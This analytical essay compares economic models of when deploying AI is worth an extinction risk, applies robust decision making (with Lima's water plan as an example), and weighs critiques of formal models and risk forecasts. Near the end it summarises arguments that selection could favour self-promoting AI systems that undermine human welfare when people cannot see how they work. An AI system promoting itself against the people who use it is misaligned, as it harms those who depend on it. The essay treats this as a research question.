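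### Firms instead of a planner

All these models assume a single decision-maker. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier paper, cites Carl Shulman's view that this assumption is the paper's main weakness. The paper treats policy on extinction risk as one worldwide decision that balances consumption against danger. In practice, a country or company that spends on safety bears the cost itself while everyone shares the benefit.

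*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the planner with competing firms that choose between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below that size. A planner's risk cutoff cannot predict what such firms will do, even if every number used to calculate it is correct.

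### The models side by side

| Model | Who counts | Options | What drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, richer version | everyone who will ever live, with discounting | adopt AI now or never | utility curvature and AI's effect on death rates |
| Harsimony, logarithmic version | the same people, but extra people add less | adopt AI now or never | the unit for counting people |
| Houlden | present and future people, with discounting | pause, then run AI for a chosen time | curvature, the discount rate and the speed of safety progress |
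| Bostrom | people now alive | launch now, later or never | the gain in lifespan and the speed of safety progress |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | present and future people, through humanity's chance of long-term survival | faster or slower progress, and spending on safety | whether danger comes from having technology or from developing it |
| Growiec and Prettner | humanity as a whole, with discounting | allow an AI takeover or do without one | curvature and the value of life |
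| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | the firms, when they choose | race faster or spend more on safety | market size and competition |

### What agreement among models proves

Several of these models reach some of the same conclusions. Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, finds that growth by itself justifies only a limited risk when gamma is well above 1. Jones and Bostrom find that much longer lives could justify a large risk. Each additional model that reaches a conclusion can make it seem more trustworthy.

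The biologist Richard Levins defended a version of this idea in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model of an ecosystem simplifies it and is therefore partly false. But if models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably does not depend on any one simplification.

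The philosopher Michael Weisberg made the argument more precise in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). Researchers look for a result that many models share, and then for the common structure that produces it. For example, many models of predators and prey imply that a pesticide that kills both pests and their predators will increase the pests' share of the total. The models differ in their details, but in all of them the predators eat the pests and keep their numbers down. This shows that the pests' share will rise in a real field if the field has that structure and nothing else interferes, but researchers need observations to tell whether those conditions hold.

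By this standard, the agreement about growth is weak evidence. Jones uses the same utility formula as Growiec and Prettner, apart from a constant and a change of scale, and both models give extinction a value of zero. With the same inputs, their equations for a one-time extinction risk are identical, so they give the same cutoff. The common result follows from the assumption in both models that the value of consumption has a ceiling.

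Climate economists have compared models more systematically. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (2018), Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues ran six models of the economy and climate with the same ranges for population growth, productivity growth and the warming that carbon dioxide causes. Uncertainty about these inputs contributed more to the spread of results than differences between the models did.

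Structure may still matter for AI. The comparison measured only the differences among those six models, so any error they shared would not have shown up in the spread. The AI models also differ in more basic ways, such as whether they count future people and whether they assume refusing the technology is safe. But the method is worth copying, because running models on the same inputs separates real disagreements from apparent ones. For example, the gap between 0.28% and 16% disappears once both calculations use the same value of life.

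The agreement between Jones and Bostrom about longer lives is somewhat better evidence, because Bostrom's simple model doesn't include consumption. But both treat extinction as no worse than the lost years of life it causes. To test whether their agreement depends on this assumption, we can make extinction twice as bad in both models by adding a further loss equal to the value of the future without AI. The cutoff in Jones's baseline with a halved death rate then falls from 29% to 17%, and Bostrom's falls from 97% to 94%. So the conclusion that longer lives can justify a large risk still holds after a moderate change to the shared assumption, but it would not hold if the next 25,800 years of humanity were given full weight.

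## Choosing when no estimate can be trusted

The highest acceptable extinction risk can be well below 1% or as high as 97%, depending on the model and its inputs. People may have to decide about AI before research narrows that range. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, is a method for such situations. Analysts look for an option that works acceptably well across many plausible futures, rather than the best option for a single forecast. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

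### How the method works

The analysts and the people who have to decide first list the options, the uncertainties that nobody involved controls, the relationships that connect actions to results (usually a computer model), and the measures of success. The analysts then run the model for each option over hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain inputs.

Jones's simulations of safety spending also varied many inputs at once, but Jones made every value in a range equally likely and averaged the results. In robust decision making, analysts keep the results separate and search them for the conditions under which each option fails. A plan that depends on dozens of uncertain inputs may fail only when two of them take bad values together. Finding those conditions often suggests a repair, so the analysts revise the options and run the model again. They repeat this until people can accept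 the remaining weaknesses or none of the available options can fix them.

Analysts can introduce probabilities at the end of the analysis. *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad's (2022) philosophical assessment of the method, describes a study from 2000 in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax with a combination of taxes and subsidies for energy-saving technology. They started from 1,611 sets of inputs and mapped the probabilities at which each policy would be better. The combination was better if two things were at least moderately likely: severe climate damage, and an economy in which adopting a new technology teaches people about it or makes it cheaper. People can use such a map without agreeing on exact probabilities, just as they can use a risk cutoff without agreeing on the exact risk.

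### Lima's water plan

Lima is a desert city of nearly 10 million people. Its water utility, SEDAPAL, had planned for 2040 using one forecast of demand and the historical flow of its rivers. *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015) describes how a team that included SEDAPAL staff tested the plan. The team considered 14 possible projects, including reservoirs, tunnels and desalination plants, which would cost about $2.7 billion in total. Success meant supplying at least 90% of demand 90% of the time.

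The team tested the projects against 300 possible futures. Yearly demand at the time was 855 million cubic metres, and in these futures it ranged from 730 million to 1,790 million. River flows ranged from 60% below past levels to 90% above. The team also repeated the analysis without three projects that might be impossible for legal or environmental reasons.

With no new projects, the system failed whenever demand passed about 920 million cubic metres, however full the rivers were. SEDAPAL expected demand to reach 1,125 million. Building all the projects helped a great deal, but ten of them gave the same reliability for about 25% less money. One reservoir reduced the supply in dry futures because it took water from the same river as a more effective treatment plant. If demand rose far above the forecast or the rivers shrank severely, no combination of projects was enough.

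Kalra and colleagues therefore recommended building in stages. Three projects, costing $794 million, belonged to the best selection whether or not the difficult ones could go ahead, so SEDAPAL could start them immediately. It would then find out whether two of the difficult projects were possible before choosing the next group. It would use later measurements of demand and river flow to decide whether it needed more projects. Four projects could wait until after 2040. According to the team, the study helped SEDAPAL postpone lower-priority projects, gain support from regulators and focus on reducing demand. The World Bank's *Preparing for Future Droughts in Lima, Peru* (2019) later applied similar methods to the city's drought plan.

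The team calls the three early projects "no-regret", which is slightly too strong. If demand and river flows stayed as they were, the existing system would remain just reliable enough, and Lima would gain little from the $794 million, nearly all of which goes to a single reservoir scheme.

### Deploying AI now, later or never

The same approach works on a small scale for AI. Suppose society can deploy AI now, wait ten years while safety research halves the risk, or never deploy it. The extinction risk of deploying now is either 1% or 20%. The benefit is either small, with growth in consumption per person rising from 2% to 10% a year, or large, in which case AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. The other inputs come from Jones's baseline with a gamma of 2.

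Never deploying AI is worth 325, as before. Deploying it now is worth (1 − δ) × U, where δ is the risk and U is 341.7 for the small benefit and 458.0 for the large one. People who wait get ten years of ordinary life, worth 55.2, and then take a smaller gamble:

55.2 + (1 − δ/2) × V.

V is the present value of everything after year ten if AI arrives then and people survive. It is 281.0 for the small benefit and 376.2 for the large one. For example, with a 20% risk and a large benefit, waiting is worth 55.2 + 0.9 × 376.2 = 393.8.

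The last two columns of the table give the probabilities that two imaginary people, an optimist and a pessimist, assign to the four futures.

| Risk now | Benefit | Deploy now | Wait ten years | Never deploy | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | large | 453.4 | 429.6 | 325 | 45% | 2% |
| 1% | small | 338.3 | 334.8 | 325 | 45% | 18% |
| 20% | large | 366.4 | 393.8 | 325 | 5% | 8% |
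| 20% | small | 273.3 | 308.1 | 325 | 5% | 72% |

The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If both choose the option with the highest expected value, the optimist should deploy now and the pessimist should never deploy, so this rule does not help people who cannot agree on the probabilities.

Another rule uses regret, which is how much better people could have done if they had known which future was coming. If they deploy now, and the risk turns out to be 20% and the benefit small, they get 273.3 when they could have had 325. Their regret is 51.7, or about 8.6 years of life per person at today's American standard of living. The rule of least maximum regret is to choose the option whose worst regret is smallest.

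A planner can also count the futures in which an option is good enough, but must first define "good enough". The table uses three standards.

| Rule | Deploy now | Wait ten years | Never deploy | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, optimist | 388 | 379 | 325 | deploy now |
| Expected value, pessimist | 296 | 322 | 325 | never deploy |
| Largest regret | 51.7 | 23.8 | 128.4 | wait |
| Futures within 10% of the best option | 3 | 4 | 2 | wait |
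| Futures within 5% of the best option | 2 | 2 | 2 | tie |
| Futures at least as good as never deploying | 3 | 3 | 4 | never deploy |

Waiting does well because it is never far from the best choice, although it is the best choice in only one future. But the choice depends heavily on the standard used. Someone who insists on doing at least as well as a world without AI will refuse AI, because refusing is the only option that meets this standard by definition.

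Knowing when each option fails is more informative than knowing which one wins. Deploying now is worse than never deploying if the risk is above Jones's cutoff, which is 4.9% with the small benefit and 29% with the large one. Waiting is worse than never deploying if today's risk is above 8% with the small benefit or 57% with the large one. If there is a 10% chance of a large benefit, expected value favours deploying now when the chance of high risk is below 14%, waiting when it is between 14% and 70%, and never deploying when it is higher. Two people who put the chance of high risk at 20% and 60% can therefore agree to wait.

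### Plans that change with the evidence

An adaptive plan, like Lima's, specifies what to do now, which indicators to watch, and which readings will change the plan. The ten-year wait is easy to improve in this way. It does badly only when the risk is high and the benefit small, so people could check again in year ten and refuse AI if that were the case. They would then get 325 in that future instead of 308.1. In all four futures, this plan is at least as good as never deploying and within 10% of the best original option. Even the pessimist should prefer it to refusing AI today, since its expected value by the pessimist's probabilities is 334, but the optimist would still deploy now.

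Nobody will know for certain in year ten which future they are in. If the risk is still 10%, deploying gains 68.8 when the benefit is large and loses 16.9 when it is small, so people should go ahead only if they think the chance of a large benefit is above about 20%. They can agree on this rule today, before anyone has a stake in a particular answer. Agreeing early also saves time later. *Radical Optionality*, a work on AI policy, describes a "pacing problem", in which technology often changes too quickly for laws and regulators to keep up.

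Lima can build a treatment plant and then see how much water people use, but people facing a one-time extinction risk would learn the growth rate only after taking it. The useful indicators are those that can be measured beforehand, in weaker AI systems or in the early stages of a gradual rollout. The table lists possible indicators for growth and population.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | How soon | Main weakness |
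|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research as AI does more of it | whether research has begun to accelerate itself | months | progress in software may not spread to other work |
| Share of spending on tasks that only people can do | whether bottlenecks are holding back growth | a few years | official statistics follow industries and jobs better than tasks |
| Long-term real interest rates | whether investors expect a great change | possibly years ahead | both growth and extinction risk raise them |
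| Consumption per person | g_ai itself | years after deployment | too late for the main decision |
| Death rates in medical trials and at each age | whether narrower AI can lengthen lives | several years | says little about lives of several centuries |
| Births at each age, and how many children people want | whether people with more money and time have larger families | yearly | final family sizes take decades to observe |
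| Computing power used to run AI systems | how many digital minds there could be | months | does not show whether they have welfare |

People also have to decide in advance how to interpret a reading, because its meaning may not be obvious. If narrower AI halved the death rate, for example, people should be more cautious about transformative AI, since they would already have longer lives without it.

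An indicator could set a deadline for deciding whether digital minds count. A population of a million digital minds would take 27 years to outnumber humans if it grew 40% a year, but less than four if it grew tenfold every year.

Adaptive plans can also delay difficult changes for too long. *Decision making for transformative change* (2023), a review of how people have used these methods, cites a concern that planners take small protective steps first and leave fundamental changes for later, when they have spent so much on the small steps that switching is harder. A government that kept renewing a ten-year wait might have a similar problem, which is a reason to fix the date and terms of the review at the start.

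### Whether the probabilities return unnoticed

Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that counting the futures in which an option succeeds still relies on probabilities. An option that succeeds in three futures out of four looks better than one that succeeds in two only if the futures are about equally likely. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this in 1972, in an early paper on robustness in planning. Their rule gives the same answer as expected value when every future has the same probability and each result scores 1 if acceptable and 0 if not.

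If so, people might as well choose their probabilities openly. The philosopher John Broome recommends this for climate policy. He accepts that the evidence does not determine the probabilities, but advises governments to make their best guess and maximise expected value. The usual objection is that a policy that is best under one guess can be catastrophic under another that fits the evidence equally well.

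Defenders of robustness could count probability assignments instead of futures. An option would then be robust if its expected value were acceptable under most of the assignments that fit the evidence, such as the optimist's and the pessimist's. But giving those two equal weight amounts to averaging them. The optimist puts the chance of high risk at 10% and the pessimist at 80%, so the average is 45%. Averaging all their probabilities this way gives expected values of 342 for deploying now, 351 for waiting and 325 for refusing. The planner still ends up with a single set of probabilities and would choose waiting by ordinary expected value.

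Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. Averaging makes sense if one of the probability assignments is correct and nobody knows which. If the evidence is too thin for any assignment to be correct, the assignments are more like members of a committee, and counting them measures how widely they agree. They are unsure how persuasive this reply is. Writers on robust decision making often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply fails when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

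The objection is weak when one option does well in every future. Waiting is within 10% of the best option in all four futures, so its expected value is within 10% of the best available whatever probabilities anyone assigns to them. When every option fails in at least one future, people can't avoid using weights, because they have to decide which failures matter most.

### Why "good enough" should beat "best"

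A planner who wants robustness could still look for the best option. Martin Starr's "domain criterion" from the 1960s selects the option that is best under the largest number of probability assignments. Mogensen and Thorstad ask why planners should instead count the assignments under which an option is merely satisfactory.

Herbert Simon introduced the idea of settling for good enough. He was describing people who examine options one at a time and stop at the first acceptable one because searching takes effort. That reason does not justify the rule here, since the planner already has all the options to compare.

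Mogensen and Thorstad draw a better argument for counting satisfactory results from voting theory. If 60% of voters prefer a mixture of taxes and subsidies for climate policy and 40% prefer a tax alone, the mixture wins. If a second mixture with a slightly larger subsidy is added and the supporters of mixtures divide evenly, each mixture gets 30% and the tax wins, although most voters still prefer either mixture to it. If people can vote for every option they find acceptable, most supporters of one mixture will also vote for the other, and the tax loses. The same argument applies when each probability assignment is treated as a voter. For AI, the choice between waiting and deploying now should not depend on whether someone lists ten-year and eleven-year waits separately.

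The argument works only if voters accept options besides their favourite. It doesn't require anyone to reject a better option that has no extra drawbacks, because planners can first find the options that are robustly good enough and then choose the best of those by another test.

Mogensen and Thorstad also argue against using regret to define what is satisfactory, though researchers at RAND often define it that way. One difficulty is that regret depends on which options are being compared. Suppose someone proposes a reckless way of deploying AI that scores 490 when the risk is low and the benefit large, and zero in the other three futures. Few people would choose it, but adding it raises the largest regret of waiting to 60.4, while the largest regret of deploying now stays at 51.7. The recommendation therefore changes from waiting to deploying now.

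These methods have no track record for long-term decisions, though one could settle some of these arguments. Researchers have studied how people use and judge the methods, but they can't yet see the results of policies meant to last for generations, and even Lima's plan runs until 2040.

### Who chooses the futures

Kalra and colleagues call their choice of 300 futures arbitrary and think that 250 or 500 might have worked as well. The number matters less than the range the futures cover and how analysts divide them. In the AI example, the three options tie when "good enough" means within 5% of the best. Suppose analysts split the future with a 20% risk and a small benefit into three, according to whether an accident, a war or deliberate misuse would cause the extinction. The option of never deploying then succeeds in four of the six futures and the other options in only two each, even though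 the split changes nothing about the world.

All four original futures also assume that waiting halves the risk. If waiting did not reduce the risk, deploying now would be better in three of the four. A planner who varied only the starting risks and benefits would miss this, because the halving is built into the model.

Real applications often have this weakness. *Decision making for transformative change* examined 44 studies that used these methods for decisions about infrastructure. About half ignored structural uncertainty entirely, and none compared different conceptions of how the system works. The methods allow such comparisons, but building several models takes more work than changing the inputs to one.

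Defenders can reply that the analysis is meant to expose omissions. Analysts search for counterexamples to their own recommendations, and anyone who thinks a future is missing can have it added, whereas critics have less to work with when given a single forecast. This does not help with futures that nobody has imagined. Mogensen and Thorstad consider whether options that hold up in every known future are also more likely to avoid disaster in unknown ones, but they are not sure that this is true.

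### Effects that nobody can weigh

Adding more futures may not help if no one can judge the most important effects of a choice. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes a simple form of this problem from a complex one. In a simple case, a driver stops to let someone cross the road. The delay changes which strangers meet and eventually who is born, and one of those people might become a tyrant or cure a disease. But there is no reason to think stopping makes either more likely, so the two possibilities cancel out in the expected value.

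In a complex case, there are specific reasons to expect both lasting benefits and lasting harm, with no clear way to weigh them against each other. Waiting ten years to deploy AI is plausibly such a case, because the delay gives safety researchers more time but could also let a less careful government take the lead. These effects do not cancel out just because nobody can compare them.

They can also overwhelm everything else in the calculation. Suppose that waiting affects who controls AI, and that this could add 100 to the value of waiting or subtract 100 from it in any of the four futures. The largest regret is then about 124 for waiting and 135 for deploying now, up from 24 and 52. Waiting still has the lower regret, but by a small margin, and both figures depend mostly on the 100, which is invented. Keeping options open also has long-run effects, so it is not an obvious solution either.

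Some effects may be easier to judge than others. The philosopher Simon Friederich distinguishes sensitive causes, whose effects depend on many details, from insensitive ones, whose effects would follow in almost any circumstances. Which country gains from a ten-year delay depends on many details, but human extinction would end human history regardless of those details. People can therefore be more confident about what extinction would prevent than about who would benefit from a delay. They would still need to judge whether the future that extinction prevented would have been good.

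### Use in fast-changing times

Advocates of these methods think they are more necessary when change is rapid. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that 75 years of unprecedented growth in human activity have made some transformation of society inevitable. He warns that experts who offer predictions in such times are sure to be surprised, which can damage trust and decisions. He recommends that they use several models, plan to learn, and work out robust policies with the public and decision-makers. In *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (2025), he includes disruptive new technologies among the results of that growth.

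RAND reports using robust decision making in areas including water, energy and coastal protection, but does not list AI. Researchers have proposed simulating how AI developers, governments and users would respond to different policies, but no completed application to AI policy appears to have been published as of December 2026.

AI would be harder to plan for than Lima's water. SEDAPAL had the authority to carry out most of its plan, and its staff accepted a common model of how water reaches the city. No single body controls the deployment of AI, and economists disagree about the basic equations. A regulator deciding how much testing to require before a company releases a new model would be closer to SEDAPAL's position. It could observe accidents and near misses within months, and tighten or relax the requirement when they crossed a level it had announced in advance.

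## When explicit models mislead, and whether they beat unaided judgement

Robust decision making changes how people use a model, but it still needs one. Some critics think equations about life after transformative AI are only guesses in mathematical notation, and that people would reason better without them. Defenders answer that people who rely on unaided judgement also make guesses, but leave them unstated.

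### Whether the numbers add anything

When Jones's paper appeared in 2023, a reader on an online forum complained that quantifying the argument added no real value, because many of the coefficients were unknown and others were opinions, such as whether extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths. A comment in the same discussion summarised the result in one sentence: people who care little about enormously wonderful or terrible futures will not sacrifice much to reach or avoid them.

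That sentence is a fair account of utility curvature, but nobody could work out from it two results that came from the algebra. In Jones's model, when gamma is well above 1, halving the death rate would justify a much larger gamble than infinite wealth would. A planner might also accept a higher total risk from a technology with a lower yearly risk.

Economists measure how much people value wealth by studying people alive today. Another reader made the stronger objection that it is absurd to apply the results to whatever exists after a singularity, which might include digital minds that copy and modify themselves. The table shows how much this objection matters even for ordinary humans by comparing two versions of Jones's utility formula, both of which make a year of life today worth six years of consumption.

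| Consumption compared with today | Added value of a year of life, gamma of 1 | Added value, gamma of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 2 times | 12% | 8% |
| 55 times | 67% | 16% |
| 36,000 times | 175% | 17% |

Researchers could hardly distinguish the two formulas by studying people who got a 10% pay rise. The formulas differ by a factor of ten at 36,000 times today's consumption, the level that 40 years of 30% growth would bring. The case for gambling on AI depends on the last two rows, but most of the evidence comes from the first two.

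This problem remains without the equations, because anyone who decides for or against AI based on its benefits has taken some view of how much great wealth is worth. The equations make it easier for other people to see that view and reject it.

### Pindyck's case against climate models

Climate economists had a similar argument a decade earlier. Their integrated assessment models combine climate science with economics to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), the MIT economist Pindyck wrote that these models tell us "very little" and called them "close to useless" for analysing policy.

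Pindyck's main example was the disagreement between William Nordhaus, whose results implied a social cost of carbon of about $20 a ton or less, and Nicholas Stern, whose results implied more than $200. He traced the gap to their inputs, above all the discount rate. Economists often discount future consumption at the rate R = ρ + γg, which is the formula for interest rates without the risk of extinction. Stern set ρ close to 0 and γ at 1, while Nordhaus used 1.5% and 2. If growth is 2% a year, Stern's R is about 2% and Nordhaus's is 5.5%. At those rates, $1,000 of damage 100 years from now counts as about $138 today for Stern and $5 for Nordhaus. Pindyck concluded that someone who has chosen a discount rate hardly needs the rest of the model.

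The models also need a damage function, which gives the economic loss at each level of warming. Nordhaus's model multiplies GDP by

L(T) = 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²),

where T is the rise in temperature and π₁ and π₂ are constants. Pindyck says that no theory or data support this formula, and that replacing T² with T³ would be just as defensible. Suppose that π₁ is zero and a modeller chooses π₂ so that 3°C of warming costs 3% of GDP. At 6°C, the squared version gives a loss of 11% and the cubed version 20%. This is the same difficulty as in the table of utility formulas, where two equations agree about familiar conditions and diverge in the extreme ones that matter most.

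Many modellers handle uncertain inputs by giving each one a probability distribution and running thousands of simulations. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, argues that people learn "nothing" from this if both the distributions and the equations are arbitrary. Even distributions with the same mean and variance can lead to very different results.

Suppose two modellers use Jones's model. One thinks AI is equally likely to add nothing or one percentage point to yearly population growth. The other gives a 90% chance of a third of a point and a 10% chance of two points. Both distributions have a mean of half a point and the same variance. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the first gives a risk cutoff of 37%, but the second makes expected welfare infinite, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

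Pindyck's most serious charge is that using a large model can be dishonest, because it gives a personal opinion a "veneer of scientific legitimacy" and a modeller who wants a particular answer can usually find inputs that produce it. He compares this with the "Limits to Growth" models of the 1970s, which predicted that the world would soon run out of natural resources. They were simple and ignored the effect of rising prices, but people trusted them partly because solving them took a computer. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an older example that did not involve a computer. The historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal output and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

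Pindyck accepts some uses of models. He credits Nordhaus's early work with helping economists understand how emissions, temperature and output affect one another. He says economists can use a model to tell a coherent story even if it can't supply the numerical details. For policy, he would ask experts how likely various catastrophes are and put their answers into a calculation that anyone can follow. In his example, there is a 20% chance that climate change cuts GDP by 10% in 50 years, a 10% chance of a 30% cut, and a 5% chance of a 50% cut. The expected loss is 7.5% of GDP.

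This is easier to follow, but the result still depends heavily on the discount rate. At 1% a year, that loss counts as 4.6% of GDP today, and at 5%, less than 0.7%. Pindyck acknowledges this and suggests trying several rates.

### Replies from people who need a number

Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, start from what regulators have to do. In 2006 the American agency that sets fuel economy standards decided that the harm from carbon emissions was too uncertain to value and left it out of its calculations, which in effect valued it at zero. A federal appeals court objected in 2008, accepting that estimates varied but holding that the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero".

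The agency's next attempt shows why Pindyck was worried. It averaged a global estimate of $14 a ton with a low value of zero for the United States, and proposed $7. Later, a group of government departments ran three models through 150,000 simulations for each of three discount rates. Lowering the rate from 5% to 3% still nearly quadrupled the estimate for 2020.

Metcalf and Stock accept that governments cannot wait for much of this uncertainty to be resolved, so they want a process that updates the official figure as knowledge improves. An earlier version of their argument, *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy* (2015), compared the models with five alternatives, including expert judgement, and concluded that the models were the best tool available. One of its tests was whether courts would see the method as arbitrary or politically motivated, which is a different question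 from whether it is accurate.

They also call the differences between the three models' estimates striking, whereas Pindyck says the choice of model hardly matters. Gillingham and colleagues compared six climate models and found that inputs mattered more than the choice of model, which gives Pindyck some support.

John Weyant, who runs a long-standing programme for comparing such models, defends them on other grounds. In Metcalf and Stock's summary, he argues that the uncertainty comes mostly from gaps in scientific and economic knowledge, and that the models only reveal it. His *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (2017) also distinguishes highly aggregated models, which calculate things like carbon prices, from detailed ones, which study particular impacts and ways of cutting emissions without necessarily adding up all the damage. Pindyck's criticism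 applies mainly to the aggregated models. *Economic Models Provide Insights Not Numbers*, from the American climate policy organisation C2ES, states a common compromise in its title.

Climate economists have kept building integrated assessment models. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) reviews newer ways of handling uncertainty, including robust decision making. These methods address some of Pindyck's complaints about simulations, but they cannot supply a damage function for temperatures no modern economy has experienced.

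The court's argument applies only partly to AI. Governments that allow or forbid the release of a powerful system are making a choice about its risks, whether or not they estimate them, but they don't necessarily need a precise cutoff. A regulator comparing the costs and benefits of a fuel standard needs a price for carbon. A regulator deciding how to test an AI system may only need to know which of several testing rules works tolerably well across the plausible risks.

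### Probabilities that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make a related case against the risk estimate that people would compare with a cutoff. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a reliable theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They think all three fail for extinction from AI.

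Astronomers can make a good estimate of how often a large asteroid will hit, even though nobody has seen it happen, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. Chevalier cites yearly odds of about 1 in 700,000 for an impact that could bring down civilisation. For extinction caused by AI, there is no equivalent record of smaller events to extrapolate from, and no physical law connects a system's capabilities to the chance of losing control of it.

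The alternative to an explicit model is unaided judgement. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in late 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quarter of estimates ends at | Median | Upper quarter begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
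| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The high estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the low estimate among superforecasters, and few people changed their minds. This disagreement also weakens the case for Pindyck's alternative. He expected climate scientists and economists to agree on at least a range of catastrophes and probabilities, but these forecasters still disagreed after months of discussion with money at stake.

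A good record on other questions does not show which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports that probability, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, their forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Showing with confidence that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The first rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high.

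Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of such numbers. They favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and reject limits on AI development because they expect those limits to increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that a sensible policy should also do well if the danger turns out to be high. This seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI, but that is a principle about liberty, and unreliable forecasts do not establish it.

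Their evidence also matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose the tournament's estimates could stand for the one-time risk in Jones's model. If the cutoff for adopting AI is 29%, as it is when AI halves the death rate, someone who puts the risk at 0.25% and someone who puts it at 12% should both adopt AI, despite their 48-fold disagreement. If the cutoff is 4.9%, only the first should. People need some kind of model to find out which case they are in, although the cutoff is uncertain too.

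Another reader pointed out that any figure of this kind, such as a 5% risk from deploying AI, means little until someone specifies how much safety work comes first. The chance that an asteroid hits the Earth can be defined as the chance if people do nothing. AI risk has no such baseline, because people build AI, and companies work on making it controllable partly because customers want products that do as they are told. Jones's cutoff can therefore be compared only with a risk defined for a specified amount of safety work.

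### Cowen's demand for a model

Some of the people who most want a formal model are sceptical of the danger from AI. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen responded to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks had argued, without a formal model, that evolution would favour AI systems over people, and put the chance of doom above 80%. Cowen asked why he had not built one, since biology and economics both have many models of selection.

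Cowen wanted it to include the fact that people choose which AI systems to keep and copy, so at least in the early stages, systems should evolve to please them. He also wanted it to include people's ability to reward AI systems for results, as an employer does with workers whose effort is hard to observe. If the systems shirked completely, people might stop investing in them.

The following month he repeated the challenge in an interview, which he posted as *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). He said that researchers who warned about COVID or climate change had offered models that others could test against data, but that he knew of none for extinction from AI. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a forum post about the interview, quotes his request: "Show us your models."

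One commenter there called any mathematical model at this stage a "pretense of knowledge" and worse than no model. In another discussion, a reader imagined someone ten million years ago asking for a tested model of how the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. Nobody could have provided one, even if the threat was real, because the two animals lived on different continents and no trend suggested such a threat. Another commenter built a simple model, sent it to Cowen, and reported that Cowen agreed it was not actual evidence.

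*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) comes closer to what Cowen wanted. In its model, the outcome depends on transparency. If people cannot see perfectly how AI systems work, machines that promote themselves destabilise any efficient use of resources, and the only stable competitive outcome cuts consumption to catastrophically low levels. The model gives no probability of catastrophe, and real markets may differ from it. But it identifies a condition that Cowen's informal argument leaves open, because people can choose the AI systems that serve them best only if they can tell which ones do.

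The lack of a model is also weak evidence of safety. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* accuses Cowen of moving from "nobody can predict how AI will go" to "it will be fine". Someone who rejects the 80% because no tested model supports it should also reject a confident estimate of 1%.

### What explicit assumptions make possible

Harsimony wants to discard models that are too sensitive to their inputs, but also thinks explicit models improve debates even when they support a conclusion the modeller finds bizarre. Harsimony found a median of 25% in a chart of published estimates of the risk from AI. A planner who believed that figure would go ahead under three of harsimony's four models and refuse only under the one that assumes more risk aversion, which has a cutoff of 8%.

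By harsimony's own standard, at least one of the three versions should be dropped, because the logarithmic version's cutoff depends heavily on the unit used to count people. Readers can discover this because harsimony published the equations. Similarly, Chevalier could compare Jones's value of life with American spending on asteroid defence because Jones had stated it. A critic has much less to test in an essay claiming that AI's benefits justify "some risk".

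However, sensitivity to inputs is an imperfect reason to reject a model. A formula that gave a cutoff of 5% whatever the inputs would pass any sensitivity test. If the right choice depends on how many people will live after AI, a good model should be sensitive to that number.

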